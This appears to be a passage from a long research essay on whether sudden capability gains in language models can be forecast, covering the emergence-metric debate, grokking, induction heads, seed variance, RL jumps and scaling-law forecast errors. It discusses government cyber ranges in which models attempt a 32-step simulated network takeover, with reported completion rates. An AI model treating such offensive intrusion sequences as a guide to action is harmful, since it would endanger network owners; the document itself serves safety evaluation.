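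The researchers next surveyed BIG-Bench for possible emergence, using an emergence score that divides the difference between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In Wei's hand-checked list, more than 92% of the BIG-Bench cases used one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice grade. That share would be weaker evidence if those two metrics also scored most of the benchmark's tasks, so comparing metrics on the same task is more informative. When the researchers used the Brier score to rescore LaMDA on tasks where it had shown emergence under multiple-choice grading, the sharp rises disappeared.

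The survey also raised the problem that some sudden rises will appear by chance. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give nearly 90,000 combinations in which to look for one.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced apparent emergence on purpose in image models where nobody had reported it. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a fixed cutoff, a reconstruction "ability" appeared suddenly. They got the same effect with networks that classify handwritten characters and digits by giving credit only when the network classified every image in a set correctly.

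The image experiments prove that a metric can create a sharp rise by itself, but not that metrics created every sharp rise in language models. The paper says explicitly that it does not claim language models never have emergent abilities. Some public accounts were less careful. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI suggested that people could perhaps put the worry about unpredictable abilities "to bed". Quanta Magazine, however, reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

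### A task with 32 steps

The per-token argument applies to any long task, with steps in place of tokens. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model has the same chance r of passing each one. Its chance of completing the attack is r³². If an attempt ends at the first failure, the average number of steps completed is r + r² + … + r³².

| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 | Chance that ten attempts include no completion |
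|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.08% | 99% |
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3.4% | 71% |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 19.4% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 27.2 | 72.5% | under 0.1% |

A tester who makes ten attempts and counts only completions will probably record zero for the first two models, about two for the third and about seven for the fourth. But the average number of steps more than doubles between the first and second models, so a tester who tracked it would have had an early warning.

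The underlying improvement is still substantial. Raising per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only nine points, but it cuts the model's failures from one step in ten to one in a hundred.

The warning is also imprecise, because a small error in the forecast for each step produces a large error in the forecast for the whole attack, even if the formula is exactly right. If a developer forecasts that the next checkpoint will pass each step with a probability of 0.97, give or take 0.01, the forecast for completing the whole attack runs from 27% to 52%.

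### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated attack with this structure, called The Last Ones. A model must break into and take over a small company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The steps include scouting the network, stealing credentials and moving from one machine to another. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the aim as extracting sensitive data from a protected database, and groups the steps into nine milestones so that testers can score partial progress.

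Until April 2026, no model had completed it. Then, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reported, Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Measured by completions, the ability appeared suddenly. But Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. *How good is Mythos?* (2026), an analysis of public test results, points out that Opus 4.6 reached 28 steps in its best attempt. Mythos Preview's average was only slightly above the trend of earlier models, although that trend was based on few models. Completions gave no trend for comparison because every earlier model had scored zero.

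The equal-steps formula gives a rough idea of how surprising the first completion should have been. Models can retry failed steps, so the chance per step here is the chance of getting past a step before the model's budget runs out. An average of 16 steps corresponds to a chance of about 0.953 per step and a 22% chance of completing the attack, so Opus 4.6 should have succeeded in about two of ten attempts. An average of 22 steps corresponds to about 0.976 per step and a 46% chance of completion, or four or five successes in ten. Both models finished less often than that. One likely reason is that some late steps are harder than the early ones, but with only ten attempts each, luck could also explain the difference. Anyone who had done this calculation for Opus 4.6 would have expected a slightly better model to complete the attack soon.

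AISI also tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which it had received by May. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed it in 3 of 10, which fits Epoch AI's account of an early Mythos version with similar cyber skills. AISI noted that notable capability jumps do not always require a new model release.

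Ten attempts at The Last Ones are too few to show this on their own. If both checkpoints had the same underlying chance of success, the newer one would have finished at least three more attempts than the older one about 13% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Together, the two results make a real improvement much more likely. Under the equal-steps formula, going from 3 to 6 completions means the chance of failing at each step fell from about 3.7% to 1.6%.

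The date of the test also affects the debate about trends. *How good is Mythos?* pooled several cyber tests and put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead of trend, compared with seven months in Epoch AI's cyber index. But it appeared before AISI published the newer checkpoint's results. It also used different benchmarks from Epoch AI's index, in which exploit development dominates.

AISI limits what it concludes from a completion because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI later built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one of them, the better-protected Zero Energy.

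### Exact success is often what matters

In 2023 Jason Wei answered the critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. His main reply was that for many tasks people want the exact answer, such as 38 for 15 + 23. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would not help measure whether the model can add.

The reply is stronger for some dangerous skills than for others. An exploit that almost works does not take control of a computer, so exact success is the right measure. But an intruder who completes 28 of an attack's 32 steps has already stolen credentials and entered several machines. For long attacks, a safety team needs to count completed steps to measure harm as well as to get a warning.

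Wei accepted that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it allowed researchers to predict the exact score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it did. In the 2022 paper, he and his colleagues had already measured loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. The loss improved in small models whose scores were still near chance, but it did not let them predict the size at which scores would begin to rise. This is an important gap in the case for a mirage. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a smooth curve often underlies a sudden gain, but it is harder to use that curve to predict a large model's score before training it.

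He also gave examples in which the smoother measures change sharply. When models transliterate text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss has a large kink. On some tasks, several metrics that give partial credit rise at the same model size as exact match. On a few tasks, performance worsens over several increases in model size and then suddenly gets much better. The choice of metric is a less natural explanation for this pattern, because a measure that only stretches or compresses progress cannot turn an improvement into a decline.

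One objection is that the curve would look continuous if researchers trained enough models of intermediate size. Wei replied that this may be true in theory, but that the curve would still be flat up to some point, and researchers could not predict the rise from the flat part.

### A threshold that survives a smoother metric

The most direct evidence from checkpoints is in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 datasets. When they plotted scores against pretraining loss, the three models fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did as well as a larger one at the same loss.

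On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, every model scored no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on up to 500 billion tokens, and these stayed close to chance on the same four datasets.

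Du and colleagues then checked whether the scoring was responsible by rescoring the checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with a continuous measure, the probability the model gave to the correct option. This measure started to improve at the same loss as accuracy did. A shortage of questions cannot explain the MMLU result either, because the test has 14,042 questions and a sampling error of only about 0.4 percentage points. The multiple-choice format is also not an obvious cause, since scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, rose from the beginning. It remains unclear whether the scoring explains the gains on the mathematical problems, because the researchers did not report a continuous measure for them.

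The Brier score did improve before the threshold, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but Du and colleagues argue that this did not reflect any skill. Consider a test with four options, each correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, which is twice as good, though neither model has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 beats guessing, and the checkpoints did not score that low until their loss reached the threshold.

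They suspect that the same problem affects the LaMDA results. On their reading of Schaeffer's graphs, which depends on a guess about how the scores were scaled, only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance on the Brier score. They raise a similar objection to the OPT checkpoint study by Xia and colleagues, which found that the probability of correct answers rose smoothly. The probabilities a model assigns to the right and wrong options can rise equally, which doesn't help it choose between them. In the OPT models, the two probabilities separated only towards the end of training.

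This reply is convincing but limited. A continuous metric is a useful warning only if it measures the skill in question. However, scores climbed gradually rather than leaping once the loss had fallen below 2.2. Frequent tests would show a developer the start of this climb, while the same curve would look like a jump if tests were infrequent.

A developer might find the threshold in advance by training a small model for a long time on the same data, since models of different sizes follow the same curve. This works only for abilities a small model can acquire. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this training text and tokenizer.

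The disagreement continues. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still describes abrupt improvements on particular tasks as hard to predict from smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents both the original claim and the metric argument and calls the suddenness contested. The 2025 survey also covers reasoning models, which depend more on RL. The metric argument has less support for these models. The formula r^32 works equally well in RL, but Schaeffer and colleagues started from the smooth loss curve of pretraining. In RL, a developer has to find another quantity, such as the number of steps completed, and check that it rises steadily.

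### What this means for premises 1 and 2

Premise 1 of the argument for halting is that the measured jump is real. The metric argument shows that success on a whole task can jump while skill at its parts grows steadily, but the jump is still a real change in what the model can do. The developer needs the whole-task score to judge how dangerous a checkpoint is, though the score on the parts is more useful for judging whether the run is behaving strangely.

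The argument weakens premise 2, that the developers' understanding of the run has failed, more. If a smoother measure had been rising on a trend that predicted the new score, they may have been watching the wrong measure. If they still have the earlier checkpoints, they can check this quickly by rescoring them on steps completed, or on the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong ones, and seeing whether the surprising checkpoint fits the curve.

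The developers should choose the smoother measure before they see the surprising result. With dozens of metrics available, someone who looks for a smooth curve afterwards will probably find one by luck, just as searching BIG-Bench will turn up some sudden rises by luck. If the chosen measure was also flat before the jump, as Du and colleagues found on MMLU, it gives the developers no reason to think they could have predicted the jump, and it doesn't weaken premise 2. Changes inside the network may still have preceded the jump, but finding them requires a different kind of test.

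Finding a smooth curve later does not mean that anyone used it in time to prepare safeguards. The choice of metric also does not change how dangerous the ability is. Mythos Preview would have taken over AISI's simulated network whichever metric AISI plotted.

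## Abrupt learning within a single training run

The studies in the metric dispute mostly compare models of different sizes, but a developer watching a training run has only one model. A single network can also change abruptly between consecutive checkpoints, sometimes even when measured with a smooth metric. Researchers have seen this many times in small networks, and in a few cases they found that a gradual change inside the network preceded the abrupt one.

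### Grokking

The best-studied case is grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later, suddenly, learns the rule behind them. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered it in a small transformer (the design behind most language models) with about 400,000 parameters. They trained it on tables of modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock. If the clock has 113 hours, 60 + 70 gives 17, because 130 is one full turn plus 17. The researchers wrote out every possible sum, trained the network on some of them and held back the rest. Each number is an arbitrary symbol to the network, so nothing in the input indicates that 8 follows 7. The network can get the training sums right by memorizing them, but it has to learn the rule to reliably get the held-back sums right.

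In the paper's most dramatic run, a network learned division on a 97-hour clock. It was nearly perfect on the training problems in under 1,000 steps, where each step is one adjustment of the parameters. It did very poorly on the held-back problems until about step 100,000 and needed nearly 1,000,000 steps to become nearly perfect on them. Someone who stopped testing at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorize.

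Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the wait. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums on a 113-hour clock, then took the finished network apart. It had learned to turn numbers into angles. Adding two numbers becomes adding two rotations, and a full turn takes care of the wraparound. To add a and b, the network gives each possible answer c a score made up mostly of terms of the form

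cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five different whole numbers k, called frequencies. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With a single frequency, some wrong answer would score 0.998, which is almost as good. Adding up five frequencies separates the right answer from the wrong ones much more clearly.

Once the researchers knew the method, they could use two measures to track how far it had developed at each earlier checkpoint. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept in its output, so it falls as the rotation method develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network starts relying on rotation instead of memory.

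The network memorized the training sums in the first 1,400 steps. From step 1,400 to step 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but the network was steadily changing, as excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. Between steps 9,400 and 14,000, the test loss suddenly dropped. By then the rotation method was complete, and weight decay, a rule that constantly shrinks the parameters, was removing the memorized answers.

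Nobody could have used these measures as a warning in that run, because the researchers learned which five frequencies mattered from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures at the end of training and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the drop would come.

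Grokking depends heavily on the training setup. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the delay between learning the training sums and learning the unseen ones disappeared, but training and test loss still fell sharply after some time. Frontier pretraining uses enormous amounts of text, so long delays after memorization are probably less of a concern there than sharp drops. However, *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites some evidence of grokking in large-scale pretraining, with different capabilities changing at different times.

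### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

Ordinary language models also go through at least one abrupt change early in pretraining. It involves attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) studied heads that continue repeated patterns. If a story has already mentioned the Dursleys, a model with such heads will predict "leys" the next time it reads "Durs". This takes two heads in different layers. The first attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The second finds where the current token last appeared and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

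"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer networks to full-scale language models. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which for a large model is 1% or 2% of the way through training. Over the same period the models became much better at using earlier text, measured by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. The difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there for the rest of training.

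The change also produced a visible bump in the loss curve, the only point in training where the curve briefly became steeper instead of steadily flattening. In small models, there is strong evidence that induction heads caused the improvement, because removing them destroyed much of the ability. In large models, the evidence is only correlational and comes from about 15 checkpoints per run.

The bump was visible because the change improved predictions throughout ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues point out that a skill such as arithmetic would be too small to see on the same curve. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) later tracked, in a small model, how much more attention a head gave to the correct label than to the wrong one. This difference rose as the loss suddenly fell, so it helps explain the change but gives no advance warning of it.

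In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) looked for changes that the loss does not show. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, with five random starts. Around epochs 230 to 250 of 600, the statistics of its correctly spelled words shifted while the loss stayed smooth. The average length of those words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. This is modest evidence of an abrupt change, because the model had only progressed from fragments to short words, and its correct vocabulary grew fastest over a longer period, from about epoch 250 to 400. The paper also uses "steps" and "epochs" interchangeably, so the number of parameter updates is unclear.

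### Identical runs with different outcomes

A training program uses a random seed, a number chosen in advance, to set the network's starting parameters and often the order of the data. In two runs that differ only in their seeds, the network can learn the same skill at very different points in training.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed abrupt learning in Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. It used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. In one task, the model read the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8 again, and had to predict the 9. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, which is less than 1% of the 143,000-step run. Probability is a continuous measure,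 so the exact-match scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues criticized cannot explain the jump.

The jump came at a different time for each seed. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Similar jumps occurred in three other tasks, including one that required identifying which person in a sentence received something.

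They then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after a jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This produced most of the gain in the earlier model. That model had already learned nearly everything else the task required, but its score did not reflect this.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied how runs end, using many more seeds. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned the general method and those that had not. They also took Qwen2.5, an open model with 500 million parameters, randomized its last attention layer and its output layer, and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. When the questions made up 10% of the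 data, some runs stayed near 0% on the exam while others reached 25%, the level of guessing, or better. When the questions made up more than 20%, every run reached about 25%. The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. The retrained models differed mostly in whether they had learned to answer in the required format, so the experiment is weak evidence about more substantial skills.

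When scores from repeated training runs fall into two clusters, the average is a misleading forecast. Suppose 30% of runs learn a skill by the fourth test and score 80, while the others score 5. The average is 27.5, which no run scores. A developer who forecasts 27.5 and sees 80 has missed by 52.5 points. The typical error of such forecasts is about 34 points, so z, the miss divided by the typical error, is only 1.5. Frontier developers can rarely afford to train the same large model enough times to measure that typical error. If they instead use the 5-point error from a test with smoother scores, z is more than 10.

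Even repeating a run with the same seed might give a different result. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites an experiment in which changing a single starting parameter by about 0.0000000001 could affect the result as much as choosing all the parameters afresh.

### Sudden gains in reinforcement learning

One cause of jumps is specific to RL. With a pass-or-fail reward, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because every attempt gets the same score.

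In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on puzzles in a programming language they had invented. The model failed one family of puzzles even with 128 attempts at each, and training it with a pass-or-fail reward did not help. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, which produced an occasional full solution, before switching back to pass or fail. For about 450 steps the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

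The same model needed no partial credit to learn to write simulations of bouncing balls. Its success rate stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to around 70%. But partial credit did not always help, and the model never produced a full solution on a harder family of puzzles.

The rarity of early successes helps to explain the long wait. Each training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, only about one step in thirteen contains any success. If one in 100 succeeds, the average step contains nearly eight. Each improvement therefore gives the model more successes to learn from, and progress speeds up.

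Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, derived a similar result for problems with many steps. In their simplified model, the strength of the learning signal from a problem with L steps is proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

where Δ is how much more probable the correct next step is than an arbitrary wrong one. For a problem with 45 steps, this is about 0.00000000000001 when Δ is 0.5, 0.0009 when it is 0.9 and 0.008 when it is 0.98. Practice on shorter problems raises Δ. If the training set also contains slightly longer problems, they start to provide a signal before the short ones have stopped, and progress is steady. If the next problems are much longer, the model masters the short ones first and then stalls until the long ones finally provide a signal, at which point it improves abruptly.

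Huang and colleagues checked this on multiplication by training Qwen models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters for 1,000 steps and testing them every 25 steps. The smaller model passed 90% within 100 steps when trained only on three-digit or four-digit numbers, but scored zero throughout when trained only on five-digit numbers. When trained on a mix of every length from three to nine digits, the model learned the lengths one after another, starting with the shortest. When the mix contained only three, six and nine digits, the model went through a long plateau and never learned the nine-digit problems. The experiments therefore support the predicted plateaus better than the predicted jumps.

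Other RL runs have been gradual. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B, an open model, over 13 checkpoints of RL on school mathematics problems. Its accuracy on the first attempt rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%. At the start, it could already solve 94.5% of the problems when given 256 attempts. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that parameters change roughly in a straight line during RL, and that RL mostly strengthens ways of reasoning established early.

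These results are compatible because a model that already solves a problem sometimes has plenty of successes to learn from and can improve steadily, while a model that almost never solves it may keep failing for a long time and then improve abruptly. Jumps are therefore most likely in skills where the model's success rate is close to zero but its partial solutions are improving.

### From small models to frontier runs

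The clearest abrupt changes occurred in models with at most a few billion parameters, on tasks far narrower than finding a flaw in a web browser. Larger Pythia models also learned the simple tasks earlier and more reliably, so a frontier model has probably acquired such skills long before its first serious test. But every model has some skills it can only just learn, and for a frontier model those may include building exploits. Nobody has published experiments with many seeds at that scale.

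Averaging is a good reason to expect smoother progress on broad skills. Suppose a test scored out of 100 depends equally on 1,000 small skills, and the model takes it 100 times during a training run, learning each skill abruptly at a random point. The score will rise by about 1 point each time, usually give or take 0.3, and will look smooth. If the test depends on only five skills, the score will usually stay the same and occasionally jump by 20 points. Baherwani and colleagues cite this kind of averaging as an explanation for why loss falls smoothly even though models learn individual skills abruptly.

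By contrast, gradual learning can produce sudden success on tasks that require a chain of steps. Suppose an attack requires ten skills, each learned at a random point in the run, and the model cannot work around a missing one. The attack succeeds only once the model learns the last skill, on average 91% of the way through the run. Until then the model scores zero, even with nine of the ten skills. Small gains on familiar steps can also produce a sudden success without any new skill, as in the 32-step attack. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains new abilities in RL this way. An average over many attacks might still rise smoothly, but one working attack is enough to do serious harm.

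### Seeing a change coming

The most practical warning comes from separately tracking the problems that the model almost never solves. Sun and colleagues recommend this because averaging in easier problems hides progress on the hard ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems became solvable during RL while others stopped being solvable, so the average could even fall as the model gained new abilities.

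For the hardest problems, the developer should run the model many times and record partial credit. Detecting a success rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 attempts, which is practical for a short puzzle but requires a lot of compute for an attack that takes hours. Testing each component skill takes less compute, and would have revealed the nine skills in the example above. In RL, the developer also chooses the training problems, and can expect plateaus and jumps wherever there is a large gap in difficulty between them.

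Measurements of the network's internals could give an earlier warning, but they are less developed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were near zero in the first RL checkpoints and then rose steadily. As with grokking, these features were identified using the end of the run. A developer might find such features in an earlier model that already has a dangerous skill, then watch for them in the next run. This would work only if the new model learned the skill in a similar way.

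After an unexpected jump in a skill, the developer can also test the checkpoints saved between the last ordinary result and the jump to find out how quickly the skill appeared and whether its component skills appeared first. If they did, the developer can look for other dangerous skills whose components are already present, because those are the most likely to appear next if training continues.

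## How well scaling laws forecast particular capabilities

A score 15 points above forecast is remarkable only if similar forecasts are usually much closer. The denominator of z is the typical forecast error, which we assumed to be 5 points in the invented runs earlier. Across dozens of ordinary benchmarks, researchers have measured typical errors from about 2 points to more than 20, depending on the task and the forecasting method.

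### Two-stage forecasting

Developers usually forecast a large model's score on a task in two stages. First, they use a scaling law to forecast the model's loss from its training compute. Then they plot smaller models' scores on the task against those models' losses, fit a curve, and read off the score at the forecast loss. The curve is often S-shaped, because scores start near a floor and end near a ceiling.

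Suppose the fitted curve for some task is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(40(L − 1.80)))

where L is the loss. A forecast loss of 1.80 gives an accuracy of 50%. If the loss forecast is 1.80 give or take 0.02, an error of about 1%, the accuracy could be anything from 31% to 69%. The same error of 0.02 around a loss of 1.90 allows only 0.8% to 3.9%. The forecast is therefore least reliable on the steep part of the curve, where a small amount of training adds the most points.

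The second stage adds its own error, because the developer had to estimate the midpoint of 1.80 from smaller models. If that estimate could also be off by 0.02, and the two errors are independent, the range widens to between 24% and 76%. If every smaller model had a loss above 2.0, they would all have scored close to zero, and the developer could hardly have estimated the midpoint.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

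The best-known early forecasts are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, the company forecast the model's final loss on its own internal code by fitting

L(C) = aC^b + c

to smaller models. C is the compute used in training, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The smaller models had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the forecast was very close.

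OpenAI also forecast a downstream capability directly from compute, without first predicting loss. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. The average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law in compute, which OpenAI fitted to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI recorded its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training began. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and showed the result for the third easiest, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

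The forecasts left out the 15 hardest problems because small models solve them too rarely for anyone to estimate a pass rate. Sudden gains are also most likely on those problems. Some other tasks stayed unpredictable, including Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Performance on it had worsened as model size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

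### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

Success on one programming benchmark doesn't show that forecasts work in general. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study led by Samir Gadre, whose team had trained models of different sizes on several bodies of text. They looked for tasks whose scores closely followed a simple curve such as

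y = a × e^(cx) + b

where y is the score and x measures the model's loss on held-out text. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, did so. The other 28 fell into five groups:

- **Inverse:** scores get worse as loss improves.
- **Nonmonotonic:** scores change direction, for example rising and then falling.
- **Noisy:** scores improve overall but scatter widely around the trend.
- **Trendless:** scores have no clear relation to loss.
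- **Breakthrough:** scores stay low, then climb steeply along an S-shaped curve.

The 39% figure is the share of tasks that fit one kind of curve in one study, and other methods might forecast some of the rest. For example, a breakthrough task counts as a failure in this figure, but a developer could fit an S-shaped curve to it once a few models' scores had begun to rise. The tasks included widely used benchmarks such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

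Lourie and colleagues then showed that the choice of text used to measure loss could reverse a result. To compare models trained on different text, researchers must measure loss on the same text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer code, training on C4 looked much better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, training on RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on C4 and worse when it was measured on code.

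Small differences in experimental setup also affected the results. Ten tasks appeared both in Gadre's study and in a later one led by Ian Magnusson. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in the first study and followed a clean curve in the second. The studies used different prompts and numbers of answer options. BoolQ scores showed a trend in the first study but none in the second, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Scores on the MMLU exam rose in both, but the curves differed greatly in shape and noise. The researchers had to set aside one of the ten tasks because an early version of the testing software contained a wrong answer key.

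As with comparisons of loss, a developer following a single run avoids much of this trouble. But it can't safely assume that its forecast error will match the error reported in someone else's paper. A reliable curve may also become unreliable if the developer changes the prompts or the mix of training text partway through the run.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Many of these benchmarks are multiple-choice, a format that can also make scores hard to forecast, even without a sudden jump. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. Schaeffer had earlier led the work arguing that many sudden gains come from the metric.

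A multiple-choice score takes several steps to compute. The tester starts with the probability the model gives the correct answer, out of everything it might write next. The tester then divides this by the total probability of all the listed options and marks the question right if the correct option has the largest share. At each step, the researchers measured how closely each question's result tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. After the division, about 40% did, and marking each question right or wrong lowered the percentage further.

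Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, since each wrong option then gets 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option. A developer therefore has to forecast both how the probability of the correct answer grows and how the remaining probability shifts among the wrong ones. For any given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

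The Brier score doesn't solve this, because it also depends on the wrong options. The shifts don't cancel out over many questions either, because a shift changes the score only when it moves a wrong option past the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question, but did not show that these trends would extrapolate.

This problem affects tests of knowledge, such as multiple-choice questions on virology. It does not explain bad forecasts of how well models build exploits or break into networks, where the model has no list of options to choose from.

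### Forecasting the score directly from compute

If two stages compound their errors, a developer can try leaving out the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple with 130 training experiments, on models of up to 17 billion parameters. For a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, they fitted

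−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If a tenfold increase in compute halves the right-hand side, a model that scores 4% will rise to 20%, then 45%, then 67% with successive tenfold increases. The formula thus produces a slow start and a steep middle without any break in the underlying law. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero.

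Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curves to smaller runs and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Their forecasts missed by an average of 2.0 points across twelve benchmarks. The error was smallest on SciQ, a set of science questions, at 0.5 points, and largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 5.6. In a separate comparison of methods, the direct law missed by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-stage method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. The researchers attribute the difference to compounding errors. On ARC Challenge, one two-stage curve fitted the smaller runs better than a direct curve did but forecast the larger ones less accurately.

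These are good results for skills that have already appeared. The researchers fitted each curve only to models scoring at least 5 points above chance, and found that forecasts became reliable only above a compute threshold that varied by task. Their models trained only on general web text stayed at chance in code and mathematics, so nobody could have forecast either skill from those curves. The study also extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7, compared with 1,000 in the GPT-4 forecast. It covers only pretraining and reports average errors, with no error range for individual forecasts.

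### Forecasting from the start of the same run

A developer testing checkpoints can also forecast from the run's own earlier scores. In the work on neural scaling laws mentioned earlier, Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this, using 144 open training runs that were each tested on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network takes the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model gave to 256,000 tokens of held-out text, and forecasts the scores for the other 80%.

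It was off by an average of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that convert loss into a score. The logistic curves used the true future loss, so all of their error came from the second stage of two-stage forecasting. Their error was about four times as large on families of models unlike those used for fitting as on new runs of a familiar kind.

The network also gives a range for each forecast, which is more useful for judging a jump than an average error. The ranges should contain 80% of the later scores, and they contained 77.6%. But a developer who treated every score above its range as a jump would still get many false alarms. If the misses are split equally between scores above and below the ranges, about seven of the 66 tasks would have scores above their ranges in a typical test.

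The errors are small partly because some of these scores vary little. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training runs would have missed by only 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network. All 66 tasks are multiple choice, and the largest model had 12 billion parameters. An error of 2 points on such tasks is a poor guide to the likely error on a programming task where a model can go from 0% to 70%.

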